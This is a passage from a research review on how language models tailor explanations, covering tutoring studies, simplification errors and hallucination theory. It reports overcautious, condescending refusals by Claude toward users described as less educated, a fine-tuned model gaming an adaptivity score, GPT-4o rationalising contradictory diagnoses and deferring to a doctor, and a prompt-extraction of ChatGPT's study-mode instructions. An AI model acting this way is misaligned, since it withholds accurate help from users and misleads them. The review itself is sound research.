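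Li, Chen and colleagues also told the models to act as weak, average or strong students. This typically changed the models' own accuracy by less than one percentage point, so a model acting as a weak student still answered correctly. Averaging the difficulty estimates from the different roles raised GPT-5's score to 0.47, but the researchers attributed this to reduced noise. A model told to "explain this to a ten-year-old" faces a similar task, because it has to work out what somebody who knows much less would find difficult. But the researchers gave the models no examples of students' mistakes, so the study doesn't show how well a model can diagnose a person whose answers it has seen.

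Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *RegulaTutor*, report results from a test that does supply such evidence. LongTutor has 1,000 cases, each with 199 records of a learner's past work. The model has to find the relevant evidence, diagnose the learner's difficulty, and teach. These are the accuracy percentages for finding evidence and for diagnosis:

| Model | Finding evidence | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
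| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 57.4 | 45.5 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 56.4 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 54.9 | 37.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 47.2 | 25.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 41.5 | 48.2 |

None of these recent models diagnosed even half of the cases correctly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro was the worst at finding evidence but the best at diagnosis, so giving a model better access to a reader's history will not necessarily help it understand the reader. When Li, Han and colleagues added a program that makes the model retrieve records and write down an interpretation before it teaches, Gemini's score for finding evidence rose to 75.6, but its diagnosis score fell to 37.6.

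Specialised training may help more. Mitton, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2026), in *Misconception Diagnosis From Student-Tutor Dialogue*, fine-tuned one model to propose misconceptions that would explain what a student had said. An embedding search then selected the most promising candidates, and a second fine-tuned model ranked them. The fine-tuned models could outperform larger commercial ones.

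### Remembering the reader and the instruction

A model's only record of the reader is the text of the conversation, which soon becomes much longer than the system prompt. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) describes earlier work that found significant drift from the original instruction within eight rounds. The suggested explanation was that the prompt loses influence as the conversation grows.

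Almasi and Kristensen-McLachlan (2025), in *Alignment Drift in CEFR-prompted LLMs for Interactive Spanish Tutoring*, told four small open models to tutor a beginner, intermediate or advanced student and to limit their Spanish accordingly. The same model also played the student. Across 360 conversations of nine turns each, the tutors wrote the easiest Spanish for beginners and the hardest for advanced students. But their Spanish became gradually harder at all three levels, and the differences between the levels shrank. Some of this may have been a reasonable reaction to the student, because the researchers had not told the model playing the student to write at any particular level, and a "beginner" may have written rather good Spanish.

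*SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found a clearer decline in longer conversations. Each of 11 models received a single instruction about form or style at the start of a 50-turn conversation. By the last turn, the share of replies that followed the instruction had fallen by 26% on average. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best of the models, lost at most 12%. When the user replaced the instruction with a new one, the models followed it about as well as they had followed the original at the start. In *Drift No More?* (2025), a small Llama model that had begun to exceed its word limit obeyed it again after a reminder. Repeating the requested level from time to time is therefore an easy remedy.

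*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found no detectable effect of length in conversations of 4 to 10 turns, and the 14 models it tested broke early instructions no more often than recent ones. The number of instructions mattered much more. With three at once, most models' success rates fell to about a third of what they were with one. These conversations were much shorter than those in *SEQUOR*, and a strong model had written the earlier replies in advance, so the models under test could not copy their own earlier mistakes. Together, the two studies suggest that a current model will probably keep following an instruction about the reader's level in a short exchange, but is less likely to do so in a long session or when given many other rules. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave five models 80 rules for a short essay, and no model wrote an essay that obeyed them all.

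### Changing the explanation and checking the result

A model may have the right information about a reader and still not use it. In *Can Large Language Models Match Tutoring System Adaptivity?*, Borchers and Shou (2025) tested whether three models that are now old, GPT-4o and two Llama 3 models, changed their teaching in response to students' errors and the skills involved. The larger Llama model was somewhat sensitive to errors, but neither it nor GPT-4o consistently taught the way good tutoring software does.

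Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz trained a model to score higher on a measure of how well it adapts to learners, but its teaching got worse. They first gave models descriptions of learners and asked for a sequence of five activities for each. For every activity, the model chose among options such as how much support to give, and a formula scored how well each choice fit the learner's description. The researchers then fine-tuned an open model to correct the lowest-scoring cases. The average score for those cases rose from 0.05 to 0.42, on a scale from −1 to 1. But when 31 trained educators rated the activities without knowing which came from the fine-tuned model, the average rating fell from 4.46 to 3.03.

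The fine-tuned model had learned to make the same choice in all five activities. If the learner never changes, the choice that scores highest for the first activity also scores highest for the fifth, so repeating it is the best strategy. But a real learner who has completed four activities with a lot of help probably needs less help with the fifth.

Checking whether an explanation has worked is also harder than it looks. *MisconceptDialogue* (2026) studied more than 5,000 dialogues in which small open models tried to correct misconceptions in mathematics. A judge model rated 81.3% of the attempts as successful, but the student could solve a new problem afterwards in 42.1% of them. A tutor that relies on how well the conversation seemed to go will often move on too soon.

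Few studies follow the whole process. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) examined 88 studies of tutoring by language models. Only 20 included an explicit estimate of what the learner knew, and 14 of those used the estimate to decide what to do next. Ten measured learning in real people, and only one of those tested whether it lasted or carried over to new material.

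### Study modes and tutoring products

Several companies now offer a version of their chatbot for learners. In July 2025, OpenAI added a study mode to ChatGPT, which asks guiding questions, gives hints and sets quizzes instead of answering outright. According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), the mode runs on system instructions that the company wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. OpenAI acknowledged that this approach leads to "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It chose written instructions because it could revise them quickly, and planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) tried several ways to get ChatGPT to reveal the instructions and received the same text each time, which suggests the text was genuine.

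Study mode is thus a fixed instruction to adapt explanations to the user. OpenAI says it sets the level from questions that assess the user's skill and from memory of earlier chats. Axios' *ChatGPT's new study mode won't give you the answers* (2025) reported that users who don't want to be questioned can switch it off at any time. Anthropic had introduced a similar Learning Mode for Claude in April 2025, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT's Study Mode will guide students to an answer step by step*.

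Other developers rely on more than a prompt. Google fine-tuned a model called LearnLM for teaching. Khanmigo, Khan Academy's tutor, has a separate "Math Agent" that passes guidance to the chatbot (*Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education*, 2026).

Even a short prompt can produce some adaptation. *What LLMs Must Forget to Teach Effectively* (2026) describes BungoBot, a tutor for premodern Japanese that runs on a brief system prompt. In two published conversations, it quickly judged each student's skill and adjusted its expectations. However, its makers had to keep adding rules, such as one limiting it to a single question at a time. Its performance also dropped suddenly in extremely long conversations.

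### Whether students learn

The best-known trial, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024), compared two fixed prompts for the same model. In the autumn of 2023, it divided nearly 1,000 students at a Turkish high school into three groups for four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with textbooks and notes. Another used GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 whose instructions were simply to act as a mathematics tutor, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. The third used GPT Tutor, which drew on input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers.

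During practice, the GPT Base group did 48% better than the textbook group and the GPT Tutor group did 127% better. The students then took an exam without any AI, and those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than the textbook group. The GPT Tutor group largely avoided this loss, but its advantage in practice did not carry over to the exam. The trial, published in *PNAS* in 2025, shows that the design of a fixed prompt can determine whether a model harms learning. It also shows that students can do much better on exercises with a model's help without learning more.

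*Generative AI alone may not be enough* (Chen, Judicke and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern among 148 students learning to write mathematical proofs. An AI tutor improved their homework but had no significant effect on their exam results.

More recent trials have been more encouraging. In the summer of 2026, *StudentBench* (Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues, 2026) gave 2,383 people a practice test for the GRE, a US exam for graduate-school applicants. Participants then spent an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and took a second test. The AI tutors ran on two short, general prompts, one for planning the lesson and one for teaching it. Both the AI and human tutors received a list of the student's mistakes. Students with an AI tutor improved by 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched the videos, or about one and a half to two extra correct answers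 out of 27. Overall, the gains from AI and human tutors were statistically equivalent, although the researchers could not establish this for the verbal section alone. The second test came straight after the lesson, so the trial doesn't show how long the gains lasted.

None of these trials isolates the effect of adaptation, because the groups also differed in other ways. Chung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, which analysed the results of 770 students in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same lessons and the same chatbot, which had instructions to withhold answers until a student had made a real effort. Half of the students worked through a fixed series of problems from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem. It estimated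 how much the student knew and how fast they were learning, partly from their attempts and their conversations with the chatbot.

On a written exam without devices, the students with adaptive problems scored 0.15 standard deviations higher, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 56th. Beginners gained 0.215 standard deviations, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. This makes sense if a fixed series suits the typical student and leaves beginners behind. However, the algorithm adapted the problems, not the explanations. The gain also seems to have come from students spending more time and making more attempts, so it may not be due to better explanations.

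Results also depend on how students use a model. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, had undergraduates study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, with or without ordinary AI tools. Those with AI did better on an unaided test, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. The gain lasted among students who had used AI as a tutor and faded among those who had let it write for them. The students chose how to use it, so differences between them may explain part of this result. Adak and colleagues also cite a study in which long-term access to Khanmigo did not automatically lead to substantial tutoring conversations.

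### Where the limit lies

The sceptic's first premise, about fixed instructions, fairly describes how many people use models. But a human teacher given only a question and the label "for a ten-year-old" could not adapt to the reader either, mainly because the teacher would have too little information.

A fixed instruction can still tell the model to ask the reader questions. *StudentBench* shows that a general prompt and a list of the student's mistakes can be enough for good teaching, but it had no comparison group of AI tutors without the list, so we can't tell how much the list contributed. The Turkish trial shows that a badly chosen instruction can do real damage.

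Once a model has enough information about the reader, how well it adapts depends on its own ability. The LongTutor results are the best evidence of this, because the models had long records of each learner's work and still misdiagnosed most of the cases. So the premise is false as a claim about what models can do, but current models adapt much less reliably than they write. Readers can partly compensate by doing some of the diagnosis themselves. For example, a reader who writes "I know that air scatters blue light, but I don't see where the blue comes from" gives the model far more useful information than their age would.

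## Whether accuracy survives simplification

Even an explanation tailored to its reader's needs has to omit some details and simplify others, and either can mislead.

### Four kinds of simplification

In one drug trial, young people with type 2 diabetes took dulaglutide once a week, at one of two doses. Over 26 weeks, the drug controlled their blood sugar better than a placebo did, but it had no effect on their body mass index (BMI). Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, use this trial as an example. Someone simplifying the result might write any of these:

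- *Omission:* "In young people with type 2 diabetes, weekly dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks."
- *Idealisation:* "Food puts sugar into the blood and insulin takes it out. Dulaglutide helps the body release insulin after a meal."
- *Overgeneralisation:* "Dulaglutide is safe and effective for young people with type 2 diabetes."
- *False statement:* "Dulaglutide lowered the young people's blood sugar and their BMI."

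The omission leaves out the doses and the BMI result, but everything in it is true. The idealisation describes a simplified body; in a real one, the liver also releases sugar. The overgeneralisation is close to what the model Llama 3.3 70B wrote. It doesn't mention the placebo or the 26 weeks, and although it may be true, this trial doesn't establish it. The false statement contradicts the trial.

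A simplification is an oversimplification if it leads the reader to a false conclusion that matters to them, and these labels don't settle whether it will. A classmate of one of the patients loses nothing by not hearing about BMI, but a parent who doesn't hear about it may wrongly assume that the drug, which belongs to the same family as Ozempic, will help their child lose weight. The idealisation shows most readers what the drug does, but it may lead a patient whose blood sugar is high before breakfast to blame last night's dinner when the cause is the liver.

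In *True Enough* (2017), the philosopher Catherine Elgin defends science's reliance on idealisations that are not strictly true, which she calls "felicitous falsehoods". The ideal gas law, for example, treats molecules as if they took up no space and did not attract each other. No real gas is like that, but the law shows how pressure, volume and temperature depend on one another. Elgin has made a similar point about a child who learns that humans descended from apes. On her account, this is not strictly true, because the common ancestor of humans and the other great apes was not strictly an ape, but the child understands more than one who thinks humans did not evolve at all.

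One objection is that the understanding we get from an idealisation comes from something true. Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that an idealisation helps by marking what makes no difference to the outcome. On this view, a physicist learns from the ideal gas law that the size of the molecules hardly affects the pressure, which is true of ordinary gases.

If Strevens is right, readers benefit fully from an idealisation only when they know which parts are unrealistic. A physicist who models gas molecules as points knows that real ones take up space, but a patient who reads that food puts sugar into the blood and insulin takes it out doesn't know what is unrealistic about that description. The explainer should therefore tell the patient where it stops being accurate.

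### Lost meanings

Omissions are fairly easy to measure when a word has several meanings. In *Simplifications are Absolutists*, Ellinger, Anschütz and Groh (2025) asked five models about 164 such English nouns. One prompt asked for a definition, another for a definition in simple language, and a third for an explanation "like I am 5 years old". A response counted as complete if it covered all the word's meanings in the lexical database WordNet, mentioned that the word had others, or asked which one the user meant.

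The researchers also tried adding a reminder that some words have more than one meaning. The table gives the percentage of complete definitions.

| Model | Plain prompt | Simple language | Five-year-old | Five-year-old, with reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B A3B | 84 | 44 | 16 | 59 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80 | 37 | 3 | 54 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79 | 31 | 5 | 40 |
| GPT-4o mini | 78 | 22 | 1 | 30 |
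| DeepSeek v3 | 69 | 25 | 2 | 50 |

GPT-4o mini gave both the animal and the sports equipment when asked to define "bat", but only the animal when asked for a simplified definition. The models also warned readers about other meanings less often when simplifying. Between 23% and 78% of the ordinary definitions included such a warning or a question about context, compared with at most 10% of those for a five-year-old.

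Simple language doesn't require leaving out definitions, as the two entries for "cat" in the Wordsmyth children's dictionary show. The reminder also restored many of the missing definitions. The models evidently had the information but treated a request for simplicity as a request for a single meaning.

Whether the loss misleads anyone depends on the reader. A child who has just seen a bat in a cave needs only one meaning of the word, and in conversation the context often makes clear which. But a definition of "culture" about music and customs may puzzle an English learner who finds the word on a laboratory report.

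Ellinger and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to judge the definitions, and its judgements mostly agreed with a human's. They did not check whether the definitions were true, so the study measures only omission, unlike the RephQA accuracy scores.

### Broader claims than the research supports

An overgeneralisation is harder to notice than a missing meaning because the sentence looks complete. Peters and Chin-Yee collected 4,900 summaries from ten models released up to early 2025. The models summarised 200 abstracts, half from general science journals and half from medical journals, and some also summarised 100 full medical articles. The prompts didn't specify an audience, so the study is more about shortening a text than adapting it to a reader's level.

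The researchers checked whether each summary turned a finding about a limited group into a claim about a whole category, put a past result into the present tense, or turned a description into a recommendation. They judged only whether a claim went beyond the original, not whether the broader claim was justified.

One study compared summaries of 100 medical articles by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek with ones that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a summary containing a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models as for the experts. If 30% of the expert summaries had a broad conclusion, for example, about 68% of the models' summaries would have one, a little over twice the experts' share. The experts' summaries did not differ significantly from the original articles in this respect. Press officers, who have more reason to exaggerate,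 might have done worse than these experts.

Asking models for accuracy generally made them more likely to add a broad conclusion that was missing from the original. The table shows the percentage of 100 medical abstracts for which each of four models did this.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 71 | 57 | 73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 48 | 58 | 61 |
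| DeepSeek | 29 | 51 | 67 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 14 | 26 | 8 |

Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies in a prompt may make them more likely, much as people told not to think of a pink elephant tend to think of one. They did not test this idea, and it doesn't explain why the step-by-step instruction, which did not mention inaccuracies, led ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek to draw broad conclusions more often.

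Summaries by the three Claude models in the study did not differ significantly from the originals in how often they contained broad conclusions, but those by Llama 3.3 70B and ChatGPT-4o contained them much more often. Newer models tended to do worse than older ones. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, greatly reduced the problem, but people who use a chatbot through its website often can't change this setting. The study included no models from 2026, so its results may not hold for current ones.

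Outright contradictions seem to be much rarer. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that model summaries of the same scientific paper at different lengths contradicted each other at most 0.4% of the time. Two annotators also checked 223 model-written statements of papers' contributions and found 92% fully supported and none unsupported. But a low contradiction rate does not rule out overgeneralisation, because a summary that says dulaglutide works does not contradict one that says it worked for 26 weeks.

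### What readers conclude

The changes in wording matter only if they affect what readers believe. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026), in *Generics in science communication*, showed conclusions from psychology and medicine to 432 people. Each conclusion appeared as a general claim ("statins reduce the risk"), in the past tense, or with a hedge such as "the study suggests". Participants rated how widely each conclusion applied on a five-point scale, from only the people studied to all people.

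On average, readers rated the general claims about a third of a point higher than the other versions. Laypeople, defined as people without a postgraduate degree, rated general claims 0.3 points higher than psychologists did and 0.5 points higher than biomedical researchers did. A scientist who writes "statins reduce the risk" may therefore wrongly expect readers to infer the claim's limits.

The researchers put the same questions to ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1, whose ratings were even higher than the laypeople's. They also asked which wording would best report a statistically significant result. Only 6% of the people preferred the general claim, while 64% preferred "this study suggests". ChatGPT-5 chose the general claim 52% of the time, partly on the grounds that it was the easiest wording for non-experts. But lay readers are likely to interpret that wording too broadly.

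The past tense is a good alternative. Participants thought past-tense claims applied less widely, but found them slightly more credible than general ones.

These ratings measure how people interpret a sentence, not how well they understand a whole explanation. Agrawal and Carpuat used a more direct method in *Do Text Simplification Systems Preserve Meaning?* (2024), asking reading-comprehension questions about simplified texts. *LLM or Human?* (2026) compares abstracts written by people, written by models, and edited by models. But it measures trust and perceived quality, so it can't show whether readers learn as much from machine-written summaries as from human ones.

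### Whether short answers are less accurate

People who want a simple explanation often want a short one too. In *Phare*, Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues (2025) gave 17 models questions in English, French and Spanish, under system prompts that were either neutral or asked for brief answers. Some questions came from satire or misinformation. One asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a certain party won an election.

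When asked for brief answers, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, with drops of up to 20%. This is probably because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. For example, a model asked to explain in two words how the sea makes the sky blue can reply "by reflection", which fits the limit but is false. A correct answer has to say that the sea doesn't make the sky blue.

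*Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) suggests that brevity can improve accuracy. Hakim tested 31 open models on 1,485 problems in mathematics, science, reading and common sense, and found 115 on which small models did better than large ones. When the prompt required a brief answer to these problems, the large models' accuracy rose by 26 percentage points. Hakim concludes that large models introduce errors by elaborating too much.

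The gain is probably inflated. Hakim selected problems that large models had done badly on with the original prompt, so almost any new prompt might have produced some improvement. Hakim did not test brevity on the other 92% of the problems. Brevity also did not help large models catch up on the reading-comprehension problems, which require combining information from several sentences.

The two studies are compatible. A length limit can stop a model from giving a correct answer and then abandoning it, but it can also leave too little room to challenge a false assumption. A strict word limit is therefore a poor choice for a reader who isn't sure that their question makes sense. Neither study covers the leading models of late 2026, and Le Jeune and colleagues deliberately left out models that reason at length before answering.

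### Answers for readers described as less educated

Naming an audience also tells a model something about the person asking, which may affect its accuracy even when the correct answer is the same for everyone. Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024), in *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, tested this by giving multiple-choice questions to GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. Before each question, they inserted a short biography of a user, varying the person's education, fluency in English and country of origin.

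On 817 questions about common misconceptions, all three models were significantly less accurate for users described as less educated or as non-native speakers than when the prompt had no biography. On 1,000 science exam questions, Claude's accuracy fell clearly for less educated users, the evidence of a decline was weaker for Llama, and GPT-4's small decline was not statistically significant. A 2026 press release, MIT News' *Study*, overstates these results by reporting significant drops for all three models on both sets of questions.

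Claude refused to answer almost 11% of questions from less educated non-native speakers, compared with under 4% when the prompt included no user biography. In some refusals, it told users that a question was outside their life experience, although it answered the same question correctly for others. The researchers judged about 44% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending or mocking.

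The biographies were partly caricatures, and few people introduce themselves this way before asking a question. But chatbots that remember earlier conversations may have similar information about their users. The researchers suggest that training on human ratings could contribute to the problem, because raters who know little about a subject may reward answers that confirm what they already believe.

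Recent studies of other models have measured related effects. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that stating any identity changed the length of answers from five current open models, but that claiming to be an expert did not make them drop safety warnings. *Lost in Translation* (Zhou, Lin and Jurgens, 2026) tested 34 open models on writing tasks and found that less fluent English prompts led to lower-quality responses. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) found that giving models a profile of the user made them leave out useful options. These results make it plausible that the problem persists, but none establishes that current models give less educated people more wrong answers.

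One remedy is to work out the answer before adapting it to the user. *Identity-Robust Language Model Generation via Content Integrity Preservation* (2026) compared answers for high-school and PhD users. Asking a model to match its style to the user increased unwanted differences between the answers for the two groups. The differences stayed small when the model first wrote an answer without knowing the user and then changed only the presentation, with a check that the content had been preserved. Users can do something similar by asking for a full answer, then a simpler version, and comparing the two.

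### Explaining a conclusion that may be wrong

Many requests for a simple explanation take a conclusion as given, as when a patient asks what a diagnosis means. On van Fraassen's account, anyone who answers a why-question is committed to the truth of the claim it asks about. If the diagnosis is wrong, a good explainer should reject the question.

In *Who Does What?*, Chappidi, Singh and Krauze (2026) tested GPT-4o on 100 radiology reports from patients with suspected pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery, usually caused by a blood clot. Half of the patients had one. For each report, the researchers asked the model to explain a positive verdict and, separately, a negative one, so one of the two verdicts was always wrong.

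GPT-4o often supported both verdicts with much the same text from the report. In one case, it explained the positive verdict by citing a small defect in an artery as a sign of an embolism, then explained the negative verdict by saying the same defect might not be enough for a definite diagnosis. Either explanation could have persuaded a reader who saw only that one.

The model's explanations did sometimes give reasons to doubt the verdict. One explanation of a false positive cited a phrase in the report that the system behind the verdict might have misread. The researchers don't say how often this happened. Simplifying the explanations for patients did not remove the problem either. One simplified explanation of a positive result said that the scan showed no sign of new or remaining clots.

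When asked to judge the reports or assess somebody else's verdict, GPT-4o was right in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the prompt. But a doctor's opinion could influence it. In six cases, it agreed with the doctor whether the prompt gave the doctor's verdict as positive or negative. The study covers one model and one medical task, and GPT-4o is now old. Still, someone who wants to check a conclusion would do better to ask for the model's judgement before revealing anyone else's.

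## What hallucination is, and why models trained on text produce it

A clear explanation is of little use if the model has made up the facts in it. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for the first author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the birthday is in autumn.

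### Hallucination, error, lying and bullshit

A *hallucination* is a plausible but false statement that a model presents as fact. Gibberish isn't a hallucination because it isn't plausible, and neither is a wrong date that the model marks as a guess, because the model isn't presenting it as fact.

Researchers define hallucination differently. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) exclude miscalculations and falsehoods that come from mistakes in the training text, such as "the Earth is flat". On the broader definition used here, the claim that the sky reflects the blue of the sea is a hallucination whether the model copied it or invented it, because the reader ends up with the same false belief. The origin still matters to anyone trying to prevent such claims. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that wrong answers do not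 always come from random guessing, because models also reproduce common human misconceptions.

On the traditional philosophical account, lying means saying something you believe is false and intending someone else to believe it. Whether language models have beliefs or intentions is disputed, but they can hallucinate either way.

Some philosophers think "hallucination" is the wrong word because it suggests a system that normally perceives the world and occasionally misperceives it. They prefer "bullshit", which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined as speech produced with indifference to truth. In their view, a model's task is to write convincing text, whether or not it is true. They call bullshit "hard" if it is intended to mislead the audience about what the speaker is doing, and "soft" if it isn't. They argue that chatbots produce at least the soft kind.

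Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, replies that models can bullshit but need not if they have suitable guardrails. Fisher uses "bullshit" to mean answering factual questions without first assessing whether the answer is true. The argument Fisher is replying to also comes close to what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy, because it describes models mainly by the task of producing likely text.

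Bullshit and hallucination can also occur separately. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) classifies empty rhetoric and paltering (misleading people with true statements) as bullshit. And if every output of a model is bullshit, whether true or false, the term doesn't help a reader decide which answers to doubt.

### Contradicting the prompt or the world

Kalai and colleagues call a hallucination *intrinsic* if it contradicts the user's prompt. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in ten separate trials, although the prompt shows there is one. *Extrinsic* hallucinations, such as the invented birthdays, contradict the training data or the outside world.

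Whether a hallucination is intrinsic can depend on what the user has supplied. If a model falsely claims that dulaglutide lowered young people's BMI, the hallucination is intrinsic when the user has pasted in the trial report, because the claim contradicts the prompt. When the user has only asked about the drug, the same claim contradicts the facts but nothing in the prompt.

Intrinsic hallucinations should be easier to prevent. Kalai and Vempala (2024), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, see no clear statistical reason why a model must contradict a document it has been given, since a program that can detect such contradictions can also filter them out. DeepSeek-R1, a model that reasons at length before answering, reliably avoids the counting error by spelling the word out. An invented birthday is harder to catch because nothing in the prompt contradicts it.

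### From judging statements to writing them

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucination by comparing the task of writing valid statements with that of judging whether a statement is valid. A writer who can't tell true birthdays from false ones will sometimes write false ones. They prove a version of this for *base models*, which have been pretrained but not post-trained.

The proof divides all the plausible statements of some kind, such as "Ada's birthday is 3 May", into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. |V| and |E| are the numbers of statements in each set. The proof assumes that the training text contains only valid statements. This makes errors easier for the model to avoid than in practice, because real training text contains mistakes that the model may copy.

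The next step is a test called "Is It Valid?" Half of its statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are valid. The other half are errors picked at random from E. The task is to label each statement as valid or as an error.

A base model can take this test without further training, because it assigns a probability to every statement. It labels a statement "valid" if that probability is greater than 1/|E| and "error" otherwise. The threshold is the probability each error would have if the model wrote only errors, all equally often.

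Kalai and colleagues then prove that:

err ≥ 2·errᵢᵢᵥ − |V|/|E| − δ

- **err** is the probability that the model writes an error.
- **errᵢᵢᵥ** is the share of the test that the model gets wrong.
- **|V|/|E|** is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is tiny when there are many ways to be wrong.
- **δ** (delta) concerns the statements above the threshold. It is the difference between how often the model writes them and how often they occur in the source of the training text.

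The model can fail the test by accepting an error or by rejecting a valid statement. Each error it accepts makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, more than twice the error's share of the test.

The argument for rejected valid statements has another step. Suppose the valid statements below the threshold make up a fifth of the source text, and therefore a tenth of the test. If δ is zero, a fifth of what the model writes must also fall below the threshold. Valid statements can make up only a little of that fifth, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|, so the rest must be errors. In both cases, the share of errors in the model's writing is at least about double the share of mistakes on the test.

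Pretraining tends to make δ small. If a model wrote the statements above the threshold too rarely, increasing all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training tends to raise those probabilities.

Kalai and colleagues describe δ as a measure of miscalibration. It compares how often a model writes certain statements with how often they occur in the source text. But calibration usually means the match between how confident a forecaster or model is and how often it is right. For example, a forecaster who gives a 30% chance of rain is well calibrated if it rains on 30% of those days. A chatbot can therefore have a large δ and still express its confidence accurately.

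### A thousand birthdays

Suppose the source text mentions 1,000 people equally often, but the training sample includes the birthdays of only 800. Ignoring leap years, each person has one correct birthday and 364 wrong ones, so |V| is 1,000 and |E| is 364,000.

A base model that predicts this text well gives each of the 800 known birthdays a probability of 1/1,000. It also gives each of the other 200 people a total probability of 1/1,000, but has to spread it over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/365,000, just below the threshold of 1/364,000.

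On the test, the model accepts the 800 known birthdays and rejects all the errors, but it also rejects the 200 correct birthdays it has never seen. Those make up a fifth of the valid half of the test, so errᵢᵢᵥ is 0.1. The known birthdays make up 80% of both the source text and the model's writing, so δ is zero. The bound is then:

err ≥ 2 × 0.1 − 1,000/364,000 − 0 ≈ 0.197

The model's actual error rate is slightly higher, at about 0.199, because it writes about the 200 unfamiliar people a fifth of the time and gets the date wrong in 364 out of 365 of those cases.

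This model could avoid every error by writing only about the 800 people whose birthdays it has seen. Known birthdays would then make up all of its writing but only 80% of the source text, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would no longer require any errors. But pretraining discourages this, because the model would give no probability to 200 people who do appear in the source text and so would predict that text worse.

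### Facts that appear only once

Nobody knows how many birthdays are missing from a model's training text, but a method that goes back to Alan Turing estimates this from the facts that appear exactly once. If a fifth of the birthday statements in a large sample concern someone whose birthday appears nowhere else in it, roughly a fifth of further statements will concern someone whose birthday the sample doesn't include. This works because a sample with many one-off facts has probably missed many others.

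Kalai and Vempala used this estimate to set a floor for hallucination, and Kalai and colleagues extended it to models that can answer "I don't know". Let s be the number of facts that appear exactly once, divided by the number of training examples, N. For birthdays, with a probability of at least 99%:

err ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

The 2 is there because each question has two valid responses, the correct date and "I don't know". The third term allows for chance in the sampling, and is about 0.12 for a million examples and about 0.002 for ten billion. If s is 0.2, N is ten billion and δ is zero, the model will give a false date at least 19% of the time.

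The proof uses the number of facts that appear once in the training data to estimate how many facts the model has never seen. The model gets those unseen facts wrong, even if it has perfectly memorised every fact that appeared once.

The floor applies only to arbitrary facts, which nobody could work out from other facts. Kalai and colleagues also discuss other causes of error. For example, an older kind of model, which predicted each word from the previous two, could not reliably complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" instead of "his mind", even with more training examples, because the words "out of" don't indicate which is correct.

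Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the theory by controlling how often each fact appeared in training. They began with simple models that predicted each item in a list of film facts from the item before it. As the share of facts that appeared once rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0% to about 50%. It did not reach 100% partly because miscalibration also rose, which lowers the minimum hallucination rate the theory predicts.

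The researchers then fine-tuned four small language models on invented biographies. For one of these, T5-Small, about 28% of the facts in the training data appeared only once. Towards the end of training, they deliberately worsened the model's calibration by repeating 5% of the examples ten times, and its hallucination rate fell by about 40%. Its accuracy when asked for particular facts stayed about the same, although ordinary training would have continued to improve it.

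The result supports the theory's prediction that a model can hallucinate less if it departs from the statistics of its training data. But the same late repetition increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Repeating examples at the start of training instead reduced hallucination in those models by 8% to 10%. Miao and Kearns also warn that a model may bring up the repeated facts too often. The models were tiny by current standards and the biographies were artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about current chatbots.

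### Why tests reward guessing

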